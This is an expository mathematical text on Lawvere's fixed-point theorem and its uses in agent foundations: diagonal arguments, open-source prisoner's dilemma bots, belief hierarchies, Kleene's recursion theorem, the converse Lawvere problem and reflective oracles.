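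A map φ: A → Y^A is *point-surjective* if every map from A to Y is φ(*a*) for some point *a* of A. Lawvere proved that if such a φ exists, every map *g*: Y → Y has a fixed point, meaning a point *y* with *g*(*y*) = *y*.

To prove it, let *f*(*a*, *x*) be the result of applying φ(*a*) to *x*. Given any *g*, define a map *h* from A to Y by

*h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*(*x*, *x*))

Because φ is point-surjective, some point *a* satisfies *f*(*a*, *x*) = *h*(*x*) for every *x*. Now take *x* = *a*:

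*f*(*a*, *a*) = *h*(*a*) = *g*(*f*(*a*, *a*))

So *f*(*a*, *a*) is a fixed point of *g*. As a string diagram, *h* is copy · *f* · *g*. The wire for *x* forks, both branches enter *f*, and the result passes through *g*.

In the category of sets, the theorem can only give impossibility results. If Y has at least two elements, some function from Y to itself has no fixed point, so no point-surjective φ exists. When Y = {0, 1}, each function from A to Y corresponds to a subset of A, and this is Cantor's theorem that no set maps onto the set of its subsets.

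Demski and Garrabrant's road under construction fits the same scheme. Let Y be the set of possible roads, and let *g*(*y*) be the road that the builders make after they see a map showing *y*. An accurate map shows a fixed point of *g*. The builders deliberately make a different road from whichever one the map shows, so *g* has no fixed point. Lawvere's theorem then implies that no list in that world can include every way a road could depend on the items in the list.

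### Three agents and a missing policy

Now let Y be {cooperate, defect} and let A be a set of agents that can recognise one another. The table entry *f*(*a*, *x*) is the move that *a* makes against *x*. Take CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, together with one agent that always cooperates and one that always defects:

| Move of ↓ against → | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
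|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | **C** | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | **D** | D |
| CliqueBot | D | D | **C** |

The diagonal entries, C, D, C, are the agents' moves against their own copies. Let *g* swap C and D. Applying *g* to the diagonal gives D, C, D, the policy of defecting against CooperateBot, cooperating with DefectBot and defecting against CliqueBot. None of the three agents follows this policy, because each makes the opposite move against its own copy.

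Three agents can follow at most three of the eight possible policies, so some policies must be missing. The diagonal gives a specific missing policy, and also works for infinite sets of agents. Since the swap has no fixed point, no set of deterministic agents realises every deterministic policy towards its own members.

Adding the missing agent leaves another policy missing. Suppose a newcomer plays D, C, D against the original three and cooperates with its own copies. The diagonal of the four-row table is then C, D, C, C, and the policy D, C, D, D is missing. If the newcomer defects against its own copies, D, C, D, C is missing instead. In both cases, the missing policy does the opposite of what every agent in the table does with its own copy. The newcomer does this for the original three, but it cannot do the opposite of what it does itself.

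The theorem therefore doesn't restrict how an agent treats other agents, and the conflict arises only when an agent faces itself. This never happens to Alexei, who is outside his game, but Emmy may face an exact copy of herself. A framework required to include an agent for every policy would be inconsistent in that case.

### What the proof needs

The argument depends on copying, because it uses *x* as both the agent that moves and the agent it faces. It also assumes that *f* is total, so every agent makes a move against every agent, including itself, and it assumes surjectivity, so some agent follows the policy *h*.

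*Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) examines how little of this structure the proof requires. The proof needs only a way to combine two objects, a copying map that is compatible with the points in use, and a designated object to play the role of 1. It doesn't need exponentials, since φ appears only through the table *f*. It doesn't need projections, so the category may lack any way of deleting data. Nor does it need (A × B) × C and A × (B × C) to be equivalent.

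Roberts gives an example that Lawvere's original version does not cover. The objects are countably infinite sets, and the only functions allowed are *finite-to-one*, meaning that each output comes from only finitely many inputs. Copying *x* to (*x*, *x*) is allowed, but the projection from A × A to A is not, because infinitely many pairs share a first element. If *F* is an allowed function from A × A to the natural numbers, then *F*(*x*, *x*) + 1 is an allowed function of *x* that differs from every row of *F*. The diagonal argument therefore works even without the usual product and its projections.

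Roberts also weakens the surjectivity assumption. For a given *g*, the proof uses only the row of the table that represents *h*. A theorist who wants to avoid the contradiction by allowing fewer policies must therefore exclude "the opposite of what *x* does with itself", since excluding only other policies would leave the contradiction in place.

Giving up copying would block the proof. Linear logic, for example, treats premises as resources to be used up and has no general rule for duplicating them. But blocking the proof doesn't show that every policy has an agent, and forbidding copying suits embedded agents poorly because other parts of the world can copy them. Restricting the policies or letting agents sometimes give no answer is more promising. Letting agents answer with probabilities is another option, since the swap leaves a fair coin's probabilities unchanged.

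### What Ann believes about Bob

Lawvere's proof uses the diagonal of a table in which one set labels both the rows and the columns. In 2006 the game theorist Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler showed that the paradox also arises in two people's beliefs about each other, even though Ann's beliefs are about Bob and Bob's are about Ann.

In their model, Ann has a set of possible states U_a and Bob has a set U_b. For each state *x* of Ann's, R_a(*x*) is the set of Bob's states that she considers possible, and R_b works the same way for Bob. Ann *believes* a property of Bob's states if every state in R_a(*x*) has it. She *assumes* the property if R_a(*x*) is exactly the set of states that have it, so an assumption is a person's strongest belief. A model is *assumption-complete* for a language if, for every property of one person's states that the language can express, the other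 person assumes it in some state.

Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Formally, *x* is in D if no state *y* in R_a(*x*) has *x* in R_b(*y*). Suppose the model is assumption-complete for a language that can express D. Then Bob has states in which he assumes D. Ann has a state *x*₀ in which she assumes that Bob is in one of those states, and therefore believes that he assumes D. Is *x*₀ in D?

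- If it is, take any state *y* that *x*₀ considers possible. In *y* Bob assumes D, so he considers *x*₀ possible. His assumption is then correct, so *x*₀ is not in D.
- If it isn't, then some state *y* that *x*₀ considers possible has *x*₀ in R_b(*y*). But R_b(*y*) is D, so *x*₀ is in D.

Either answer leads to a contradiction, so no assumption-complete model exists for a language that can express D and the property of assuming it. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that first-order logic, applied to the model itself, is such a language.

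Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, reduce this argument to Lawvere's by composing the two relations. Let R(*x*, *x*′) mean that Ann, in state *x*, thinks it possible that Bob thinks *x*′ possible. Both *x* and *x*′ are states of Ann's, so R is a table with a diagonal. Given any property *p* of her states, let *x*₀ be a state that considers at least one state of Bob's possible and believes that he assumes *p*. Then R(*x*₀, *x*) holds exactly when *x* has *p*, so every expressible property is a row of R. Negation serves as the swap.

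Neither relation alone refers to the person who holds the beliefs. Self-reference appears only when we compose the two relations. Someone using a compositional framework could therefore check that neither part refers to itself and still build a whole that does.

Abramsky and Zvesper prove that the same problem arises for longer chains of people, in which the first person believes that the second believes, and so on, until the last person assumes something about the first. Under the corresponding conditions, the composite relation again has every expressible property as a row. They also characterise the relations that preserve this feature under composition. Call a relation *belief-complete* if, for every property in the language, there is a state in which a person believes that property and considers at least one state possible. As long as the language can express the assumptions involved,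 a relation is belief-complete if and only if composing it with any assumption-complete relation gives another assumption-complete relation.

The proof uses only "and" and "there exists", a fragment known as regular logic, so it holds in every category that can interpret them, including many categories of spaces and algebras. Under the assumptions, every operator on propositions has a fixed point. This is a contradiction only if the language contains an operator without a fixed point, such as ordinary negation. If the language has only *monotone* operators, for which weakening the input never strengthens the output, fixed points often exist and the paradox need not arise.

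### Beliefs about beliefs

Brandenburger and Keisler had already built an assumption-complete model for a language without negation. Abramsky and Zvesper find such models by solving a pair of equations. Let S_a and S_b be the sets of strategies that Ann and Bob can choose from. Each person also has a *type*, which records what that person assumes about the other's strategy and type:

T_a ≅ **P**(S_b × T_b)

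T_b ≅ **P**(S_a × T_a)

Here **P** gives the sets that a person can assume. By Cantor's theorem, the equations would have no solution for ordinary non-empty sets of strategies if **P** gave all subsets, so it must give only some of the subsets.

A person's assumption is then part of a coalgebra, the structure used earlier to describe systems with polynomial interfaces. A coalgebra is *final* if every other coalgebra of its kind maps into it in exactly one way. Joachim Lambek proved that the structure map of a final coalgebra is an isomorphism, as the two equations require. Shapiro and Spivak's system of all schedules for changing connections also has the defining property of a final coalgebra.

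A standard way to construct a final coalgebra is to approximate it level by level. Suppose each person can cooperate or defect. At the lowest level, Ann's type is the set of Bob's moves she considers possible, so there are 2² = 4 types. At the next level, her type is a set of pairs, each containing a move and one of Bob's four lowest-level types, so there are 2⁸ = 256. The level after that has 2⁵¹² types. The infinite sequence of levels gives a full hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. For some choices of **P** this already gives the final coalgebra, but for others the construction must continue beyond that sequence.

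Abramsky and Zvesper describe three kinds of solution. In ordinary sets, **P** gives only the subsets below some size, or only the finite ones in the simplest version. In Stone spaces, a class of topological spaces closely tied to Boolean logic, **P** gives the closed subsets. This model supports "and", "or", both quantifiers, and the operations "believes" and "assumes". The third solution uses ordered structures from the semantics of programming languages.

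The finite version contains beliefs that run in a circle. Let *x* be a type of Ann's that assumes Bob will cooperate and has type *y*, and let *y* be a type of Bob's that assumes Ann will cooperate and has type *x*:

*x* = {(cooperate, *y*)}

*y* = {(cooperate, *x*)}

These two equations describe a small coalgebra, so the unique map from it to the final coalgebra gives types that satisfy them. Ann's state therefore contains a model of Bob that contains a model of her, and neither has to store infinitely many layers separately. D is still a set in this model, but it must be infinite if each person has finitely many strategies. No type can assume D, which is how the model avoids the paradox.

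*A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics for Strategic Games* (Blumensath and Winschel, 2017) uses coalgebras to build large games out of smaller ones. Its intended applications include belief hierarchies of this kind. In one example, the state of the game is a network of friendships, and the players change the network they belong to by starting and ending friendships.

Final coalgebras thus partly allow a model of the world to sit inside the world it models. Types can describe each other as completely as the language allows. But they are static descriptions, and the equations don't provide a way for Ann to compute her beliefs or use them to choose a move.

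### Policies that may leave the answer open

A restriction can also let agents realise every allowed *behaviour*. Higuchi gives an example in which each agent is a set of natural numbers. Every number codes an instruction of the form "output *n* once the input contains all of *u*", where *u* is a finite set. In this coding, 14 means "always output 4" and 98 means "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The agent {14, 98} therefore outputs {4, 7} when its input is {1, 2}. Given itself as input, it outputs only {4}, since it contains neither 1 nor 2.

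Higuchi proves that these agents realise every *Scott-continuous* behaviour. A behaviour is Scott-continuous if each output can be produced from some finite part of the input, and if enlarging the input never removes an output. Lawvere's theorem then implies that every Scott-continuous behaviour has a fixed point.

Let output 0 mean "cooperate" and output 1 mean "defect". The contrary policy outputs 1 if *x* outputs 0 when applied to itself, and 0 if *x* outputs 1 when applied to itself. This policy is Scott-continuous, so some agent follows it. When that agent is applied to itself, it outputs 0 exactly when it outputs 1, so it must output both or neither. There is no contradiction, because agents no longer have to give exactly one answer.

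The restriction is a serious limitation in this setting, since no Scott-continuous policy can react to the absence of something. CliqueBot isn't Scott-continuous, because it stops cooperating when its opponent gains a single extra instruction. Ordinary programs can react to such differences, and they avoid conflict with Lawvere's theorem because they can run forever.

### Programs that obtain their own code

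Number all programs, and write φₑ(*x*) for the result of running program *e* on input *x*, if it halts. A *universal evaluator* U is a program that can run all the others, so that U(*e*, *x*) = φₑ(*x*). No such evaluator exists for the programs that always halt with a move, because the program that computes U(*x*, *x*) and makes the opposite move would also always halt with a move, but U would not cover it. If programs are allowed to run forever, both U and this contrary program exist. Let *p* be the contrary program's number. If *p* halted with a move on input *p*, it would have to make the opposite of its own move, so *p* never halts on input *p*.

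This cannot be repaired with a program H that tells whether *x* halts when run on *x*, because no such program exists. This is Alan Turing's result that the halting problem is undecidable. If H existed, the contrary program could run H first and cooperate whenever H outputs "no". It would then always halt, including when run on its own number, and its move would again have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

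The same diagonal has a constructive use. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for every computable function *t* that turns programs into programs and always halts, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like its own transformed version:

φₑ = φ_*t*(*e*)

Higuchi's proof starts with a computable function *q*. Given *x*, *q* returns a program that runs *x* on *x* and, if this yields a program *v*, runs *v* on the input. Let *b* be a program that computes *t*(*q*(*x*)) from *x*, and let *e* = *q*(*b*). When *e* runs, it first runs *b* on *b*, which gives *t*(*q*(*b*)) = *t*(*e*), and then runs *t*(*e*) on the input. So *e* and *t*(*e*) compute the same function.

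A fixed point of *t* here is a program that behaves the same as its transformed version, though the two texts may differ. For example, if *t* adds 1 to a program's number, no program equals its transformed version, but the theorem still guarantees that some program behaves exactly like the next one on the list.

Programs can therefore use their own code. For any computable function *f* of a program and an input, there is a program *p* such that running *p* on *x* gives *f*(*p*, *x*). CliqueBot is the *p* we get when *f*(*p*, *x*) is "cooperate" if *x* = *p* and "defect" otherwise. A program of this kind can print its own code, as a quine does, but it can also measure or analyse that code like any other data.

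But a program that tries to determine its own answer by running itself can get stuck. For example, a mirror program *m* runs its opponent on *m* and copies the opponent's move. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Against its own copy, each run of *m* would have to contain another complete run of *m* on *m*, plus some further steps. No finite run can do this, so the program never makes a move. DupocBot avoids this regress by searching for a proof of bounded length instead of running its opponent.

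### The evaluator as a box

Pavlovic (2012), in *Monoidal computer I*, presents these results as string diagrams. A *monoidal computer* is a symmetric monoidal category in which every type of data has operations for copying, deleting and comparing. One type, Ξ, contains all programs. For any types L and M, there is an evaluator box

*u*: Ξ ⊗ L → M

such that every computation from L to M results from placing some program on the Ξ wire. Further boxes, called partial evaluators, take a program and some of its inputs and return a program that waits for the rest. In the standard example, data are strings of bits and the boxes are partial computable functions.

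Lawvere's proof carries over to these diagrams. The box Φ copies a program and evaluates it on itself. A computation *k* gets a fixed point when Φ is given a program for "first Φ, then *k*". Φ runs that program on itself, so its output equals *k* applied to that same output. No number is a fixed point of "add 1", so Pavlovic concludes that a computer whose programs are numbers must contain computations that never return a number. He then adds a partial evaluator to the diagram and obtains Kleene's theorem, which gives a program that uses its own code.

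*Monoidal computer III* (Pavlovic and Yahia, 2017) compares this structure with cartesian closed categories. In a cartesian closed category, each pair of types has its own exponential, an object with one element for each behaviour. A monoidal computer has a single type of programs for all computations, because a program can run on itself only if programs are also a type of input. Many programs may describe the same computation, and the category has no general operation that takes a computation and returns its program. Pavlovic and Yahia write that if every computation were total, the model would contain a simpler one in which each computation has exactly one program. So in a model where differences of code matter, some computations must fail to halt.

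The diagrams express this failure through deletion. Running a total computation and deleting its output has the same effect as deleting its input straight away. If the computation might not halt, the two differ, because the run may never finish.

*Turing categories*, introduced by Robin Cockett and Pieter Hofstra, take partial maps as basic. Each map has a companion map that specifies the inputs on which it is defined. One object contains codes for all maps, and an application map runs them. For every family of maps, a total map assigns a code to each member, but the assignment need not be unique. A Turing category therefore resembles a cartesian closed category in which one object of codes replaces all the exponentials.

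These categories remove one difficulty with putting source code on a wire, which is that a box could display one program and run another. With an evaluator, the modeller can draw the two players of the open-source prisoner's dilemma as data, *p* and *q*, and copy each. One evaluator runs *p* on input *q*, and another runs *q* on input *p*. The text that the opponent reads and the text that runs come from the same wire, so they must be the same, which Duclaux and colleagues had to stipulate.

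Pavlovic also derives Rice's theorem, that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. An agent that has another agent's code can check whether it contains a given word, but no general method can determine from the code whether that agent will always cooperate.

Programs in these diagrams can read, copy and rewrite one another, but none of them can damage the evaluator, the box that runs them. A monoidal computer therefore embeds an agent's code but not the machine that executes it, whereas a physical agent's processor is as exposed to the rest of the world as its memory.

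## Agents that answer with probabilities: reflective oracles and the converse Lawvere problem

Lawvere's theorem rules out any set of agents that realises every deterministic policy, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" has no fixed point. Suppose an agent's answer is a probability *p* of cooperating. The swap then sends *p* to 1 − *p*, so it leaves ½ unchanged. Every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, by the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Lawvere's theorem therefore does not rule out a set of such agents that realises every continuous policy. Garrabrant posed the existence of such a set as an open problem in 2017.

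### Every continuous policy has an agent

The *converse Lawvere problem* asks whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection

X → [0, 1]^X

A topological space is a set with enough structure to define continuous functions on it, and [0, 1]^X is the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. Lawvere's theorem derives fixed points from a surjection, but here we already have the fixed points and want to find the surjection.

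X can be read as a space of agents. Each agent sees one other agent and nothing else, and *f*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* cooperates with *b*. A policy is a continuous function *h* from X to [0, 1]. Surjectivity means that for every policy *h*, some agent *a* satisfies *f*(*a*, *b*) = *h*(*b*) for all *b*. Continuity of the surjection means a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy. Without this continuity, a rule that responds smoothly to an opponent's policy might not respond smoothly to the opponent, and so might not be any agent's policy.

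Continuity prevents agents from playing some best replies exactly. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. If the second player shows heads with probability *q*, the first should show heads when *q* > ½ and tails when *q* < ½. This best reply jumps at ½, so no agent in a space with a continuous range of opponents can play it exactly.

No such X exists if a circle replaces the interval, since a rotation of the circle moves every point. A successful construction must therefore use a property that distinguishes an interval from a circle. The surjection also cannot have a continuous right inverse, which would choose an agent for each policy continuously. Lawvere's proof would then give each continuous function *g* on [0, 1] a fixed point that varied continuously with *g*. This is impossible because the function *g*ₜ(*x*) = *x* + *t*,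 cut off at 0 and 1, has 1 as its only fixed point when *t* is slightly positive and 0 when *t* is slightly negative, so the fixed point jumps as *t* passes zero.

### FairBot and UnfairBot

One agent we might want in X is a FairBot, F, which cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it:

*f*(F, *b*) = *f*(*b*, F) for every *b*

DupocBot is less fair than this, because it may fail to find a proof and defect against an opponent that cooperates.

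Surjectivity is not obviously enough to give a FairBot. For any fixed agent *a*, the policy that sends *b* to *f*(*b*, *a*) is continuous, so by surjectivity some agent *a*′ follows it. But *a*′ treats *b* the way *b* treats *a*, which may not be the way *b* treats *a*′. A stronger property is enough. The function *f* is *ubiquitous* if, for every continuous function *e* from agents to policies, some agent *a* has the policy *e*(*a*). Taking *e* to be constant shows that a ubiquitous *f* is surjective. Taking *e*(*a*) to be the policy that sends *b* to *f*(*b*, *a*) gives a FairBot, an agent that treats every *b* the way *b* treats it.

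The same property gives an UnfairBot, U, with *f*(U, *b*) = 1 − *f*(*b*, U). Let *p* be the probability that FairBot cooperates with UnfairBot. By FairBot's rule, UnfairBot cooperates with probability *p*, and by its own rule, it cooperates with probability 1 − *p*. So *p* = 1 − *p*, and both cooperate with probability ½. If both agents had to choose a definite move, no pair of moves would satisfy both rules, because FairBot would have to match UnfairBot's move while UnfairBot did the opposite of FairBot's.

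### Partial answers

Even when every function has a fixed point, other obstacles may rule out a surjection. Trimble gives an example in *Cantor's theorem for posets*. A *poset* is a set with an ordering, and a function between posets is monotone if it preserves the ordering. The poset 2 has elements 0 and 1, with 0 before 1. Its only monotone functions to itself are the two constants and the identity, and each has a fixed point. But Trimble proves that no poset Y has a monotone surjection onto 2^Y, the poset of monotone functions from Y to 2.

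Suppose the agents are the numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on, and a policy outputs 1 to cooperate with an agent and 0 otherwise. A monotone policy either never cooperates or cooperates with every agent from some threshold upwards. There are as many of these policies as there are agents, so counting doesn't rule out a surjection from agents to policies. But the function must be monotone, so later agents are at least as cooperative as earlier ones. Once one agent has the threshold 5, all later agents have thresholds of at most 5, so the agents realise only finitely many policies.

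For topological spaces there are several negative results. Suppose X has a distance *d* and that *f* is *uniformly* continuous, so that a single margin δ works everywhere: opponents closer together than δ get responses from any given agent that differ by less than ½. Agents need this kind of continuity if they are to compute their responses to a given precision with resources that do not depend on the opponent. If all the points of X are at least some fixed distance apart, every function on X is uniformly continuous, and Cantor's theorem rules out a surjection. Otherwise, choose two different agents *x* and *y* closer together than δ, and consider the policy

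*h*(*z*) = min(1, *d*(*x*, *z*) / *d*(*x*, *y*))

This policy is uniformly continuous, but it gives 0 for *x* and 1 for *y*, so no agent in X is responsive enough to follow it. Such a policy exists however responsive the agents are.

Ordinary continuity is harder to rule out because the margin may shrink from one agent to the next. A different argument rules out every metric space X that is a union of countably many compact pieces (such as closed, bounded regions of ordinary space). The argument considers only how policies respond to a sequence of agents that approaches a limit. The possible patterns of response form a complete metric space, and each compact piece of X supplies only a thin subset of it. By the Baire category theorem, countably many such subsets cannot fill the space. This excludes lines, spheres and all other manifolds, countable unions of manifolds in a metric space, the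 rational numbers, and every locally compact Polish space. Polish spaces have a complete metric and a countable dense subset, and they are well suited to computing with continuous quantities.

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims a complete negative answer, for every space X on which the exponential [0, 1]^X exists. The proof relies on a model of RCA₀, a weak system of arithmetic in which, roughly, only computable sets need to exist. This model is supposed to contain a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point in the model. But RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, and applying that theorem to *g*(*x*) − *x* shows that every continuous function *g* from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Bauer and Hanson (2026), in *The Countable Reals*, point out that a counterexample does exist in two dimensions, because a result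 of Orevkov gives a computable version of mathematics in which some continuous function from a square to itself has no fixed point. The step from the square to the interval seems to be a mistake.

McCallum also claims a positive answer to a relaxed version of the problem, which gives the set of agents one topology when they act and a coarser one when others observe them. The agents are strings of 0s and 1s of uncountable length. The theorem applies to a class of spaces that includes solid balls of every dimension, and it implies that every continuous function from such a space to itself has a fixed point. Each space in the class must be contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point, but McCallum says the proof makes no essential use of this requirement. The circle meets every other requirement, and rotating it by half a turn moves every point, so the proof must contain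 an error. Neither claim settles the topological problem, which is best treated as open.

### Reflective oracles

One way around the topological obstacle is to make the agents numbered programs that can toss coins and give them all access to an *oracle*, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. An agent can ask the oracle whether a program *a*, run on input *b*, outputs 1 with probability greater than a rational number *r*. The program *a* may itself consult the same oracle.

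The oracle O is *reflective* if it obeys two rules:

- If *a* outputs 1 on *b* with probability greater than *r*, O answers yes.
- If *a* outputs something other than 0, or runs forever, with total probability less than *r*, O answers no.

In all other cases O may answer at random, with any bias. For a program that always halts with 0 or 1, O has this freedom only when the probability is exactly *r*.

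The freedom is necessary because a program can do the opposite of what O predicts. Suppose a program queries O about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If O answers yes with probability *s*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *s*. If 1 − *s* is above ½, the first rule requires *s* = 1, but then 1 − *s* is 0. If 1 − *s* is below ½, the second rule requires *s* = 0, but then 1 − *s* is 1. The only consistent value is *s* = ½, so O must answer yes or no with equal probability.

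Programs that run forever still need attention, since an agent has to give an answer. The *totalizing lemma* turns any program *a* into a program τ(*a*) that halts with probability 1 and outputs each of 0 and 1 at least as often as *a* does. The new program works by binary search. It keeps an interval, which starts as [0, 1], and in each round it does the following:

1. It asks O whether the probability that *a* outputs 1 is greater than the midpoint of the interval.
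2. It tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops, with output 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no.
3. On heads it moves to the upper half of the interval after a yes, or to the lower half after a no, and starts another round.

Suppose *a* outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. τ(*a*) first queries the oracle about whether this probability is above 0.5. The answer is yes, so τ(*a*) stops with output 1 half the time. Otherwise it queries about 0.75 and gets a no, which adds 0.25 to the probability of output 0. The next query is about 0.625, and the yes adds 0.125 to the probability of output 1. The totals are now 0.625 for output 1 and 0.25 for output 0, and later rounds bring them to 0.7 and 0.3. In general, when the search has narrowed to an interval from *l* to *u*, the program has output 1 with probability *l* and 0 with probability 1 − *u*. The program takes two rounds on average.

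If *a* outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the rules fix O's answers only for probabilities below 0.3 and above 0.8. The search then ends at a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, determined by O's answers in that range.

Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that τ(*a*) outputs 1 on *b*. A program with access to O can output 1 with exactly this probability, so *f* is computable relative to O. Suppose a policy *h* is computed by some program *a*, meaning that *a* always halts and outputs 1 on each *b* with probability *h*(*b*). Because *a* always halts, τ(*a*) has the same output probabilities, so *f*(*a*, *b*) = *h*(*b*) for every *b*. Every policy that a program with the oracle can compute therefore has an agent, which gives a computable analogue of the surjection sought in the converse Lawvere problem. Without the oracle, no program that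 always halts can evaluate all programs that always halt, but here even the contrary policy 1 − *f*(*x*, *x*) has an agent, which cooperates with itself with probability ½.

The computable version is ubiquitous too. By Kleene's theorem, a program can obtain its own number *n*, so given a computable function *e* from agents to policies, it can follow the policy *e*(*n*). FairBot obtains its own number F and, against an agent *b*, runs τ(*b*) on F and copies the output. Unlike the mirror program, FairBot finishes even against its own copy, because τ(*b*) queries the oracle about *b* instead of running *b*.

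These agents can also play best replies. In matching pennies, the first player can ask O whether its opponent shows heads with probability greater than ½, and show heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The second can ask the same question about the first, and show tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the first player's probability of heads were above ½, the second would always show tails, so the first would always show tails too, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if it is below ½. Both players must therefore show heads with probability ½, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. They can do so, even though each policy jumps between always heads and always tails at ½, because O can answer randomly when the probability it is asked about is exactly ½.

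Reflective oracles exist by a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions whose values are convex sets. Each possible oracle determines how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers the two rules allow. A reflective oracle is one whose answers are among those allowed. Garrabrant also posed his problem because a surjection onto [0, 1]^X would make it possible to derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's, which would connect two families of fixed-point theorems. The computable version yields such a proof of Brouwer's theorem, but the proof is circular because Kakutani's theorem already includes Brouwer's.

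No program can replace the oracle. Suppose a program could compute the bias of O's answers. Another program could then use it to predict whether *x*, run on *x*, outputs 1, round the prediction to a definite yes or no, and do the opposite with certainty. Running this second program on itself would break one of the two rules. But Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the right value, though the series doesn't show when a guess is accurate enough.

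### A world where the real numbers form a list

The theorem about *f* describes programs but does not place them in a category. The natural next step would be to find a cartesian closed category whose arrows are the functions that programs with the oracle can compute, and in which [0, 1]^ℕ is an exponential object. A good candidate would be a *topos*, a cartesian closed category with enough further structure to interpret mathematical reasoning, although some classical principles may fail in it.

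Bauer and Hanson construct a topos that has the right surjection. They start from a sequence μ of numbers in [0, 1] that Joseph Miller discovered. A string of bits can encode all the binary digits of μ's terms, and several strings may encode the same sequence, since a number such as ½ can be written as 0.1000… or as 0.0111…. Machine *n* computes a real number from μ if it produces approximations to that same number from every string that encodes μ. In Miller's sequence, whenever machine *n* computes a number in [0, 1] from μ, that number is the *n*th term.

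Cantor's argument does not rule out such a list. Given a string that encodes μ, a machine can compute a number that differs from every term, but that number may depend on which string the machine receives. A number counts as computed from μ only if the machine produces it from every string that encodes μ.

The existence proof resembles the one for reflective oracles. For any candidate sequence, each machine determines an interval of possible values. The interval is a single point if the machine computes a number from the sequence, and may be wider if the machine runs forever or gives different numbers for different strings. An infinite-dimensional analogue of Kakutani's theorem gives a sequence whose *n*th term lies in the *n*th interval for every *n*. As with the oracle, the machines fix some of the values and leave others free.

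In the topos, each function must be computed by a program that works whichever string encodes μ. Bauer and Hanson prove that the topos has a surjection from ℕ onto [0, 1], and then one from ℕ onto [0, 1]^ℕ. The second solves the converse Lawvere problem inside the topos, with natural numbers as the agents. Lawvere's theorem then gives Brouwer's theorem in every finite dimension and in a countably infinite one. There is no surjection from ℕ onto the sequences of points on a circle, because rotations have no fixed points, so the topos passes the test that McCallum's proof fails.

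The law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice both fail in this topos. No function from real numbers to real numbers has a jump, so an agent cannot change its move abruptly when its opponent's probability crosses ½. Yet any two real numbers *p* and *q* satisfy *p* ≤ *q* or *q* ≤ *p*. This is close to what a reflective oracle provides when it compares two numbers and may give either answer at a tie. The choice of answer must depend on how the numbers are presented, because a function of *p* and *q* alone that made the choice would have a jump.

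Bauer and Hanson wanted to show that the real numbers can be listed in intuitionistic mathematics, and their aim did not involve agents. So far, the connection with reflective oracles rests on a resemblance between the two constructions. Making the connection a theorem would require building a topos from a reflective oracle instead of μ and proving that the topos's arrows are the functions that programs with the oracle can compute.

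### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective oracles also solve a problem about learning. A Bayesian agent whose prior gives positive weight to the truth, a condition known as a *grain of truth*, will eventually predict as well as if it knew the truth. This condition is hard to meet when two agents are learning about each other. Each has a list of policies the other might follow and computes its own best policy from its beliefs, but that policy may be missing from the other agent's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. To meet the condition, a list must be a fixed point of this process, meaning that it already contains the best policies of the agents that reason with it.

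The list of all universes that ordinary programs can approximate from below does not meet this requirement because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, an agent that reasons over the whole list is harder to compute than anything on it. They credit Leike and colleagues (2016) and Wyeth and colleagues (2025) with solutions for agents that hold beliefs only about their environment. The 2016 solution replaces ordinary programs with programs that have a reflective oracle, so that AIXI-like agents appear among one another's hypotheses. With the limit-computable oracle, these agents are also limit computable, though nobody can run one exactly.

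Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They prove a convergence theorem for agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead. The theorem assumes that every agent has a grain of truth and meets a further condition on its uncertainty, that planning horizons grow without bound, and that planning errors shrink to zero. Then, for any margins ε and δ, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, each agent's policy is within δ of the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are within ε of the true probabilities of its future actions and observations.

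This is an equilibrium in a weak sense. The agents' observations no longer contradict their beliefs, but the agents may still be wrong about the consequences of actions they never take. If their horizon is fixed rather than growing, the theorem needs an extra assumption, roughly that an unusual action does not leave the agent much further from optimal play than its usual actions do. Meulemans and colleagues show that this assumption fails for mixtures over all programs, the case they care about most.

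Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. A reflective oracle answers questions about single programs, whereas this one answers whether the mixture ρ gives the next bit *b* a probability greater than *r* after the history *x*. ρ is an average over all programs that can use this same oracle. The oracle is therefore defined through predictions that depend on it, and they prove that a consistent version exists.

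The new oracle more naturally handles programs that run forever. A reflective oracle may assign their missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, as in the example with 0.3 and 0.2, while the inductor leaves that probability out of the mixture. However, all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future. Reflective oracles allow agents with different priors and unlimited horizons. Meulemans and colleagues leave combining these advantages to future work.

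### Whether the parts determine the outcome

Let F and G be two FairBots with different program texts. If F cooperates with probability *x* and G with probability *y*, F's rule sets *x* = *y* and G's sets *y* = *x*, so any shared value from 0 to 1 satisfies both. The agents may always cooperate, always defect or cooperate with any probability in between, and the programs provide no basis for choosing among these outcomes.

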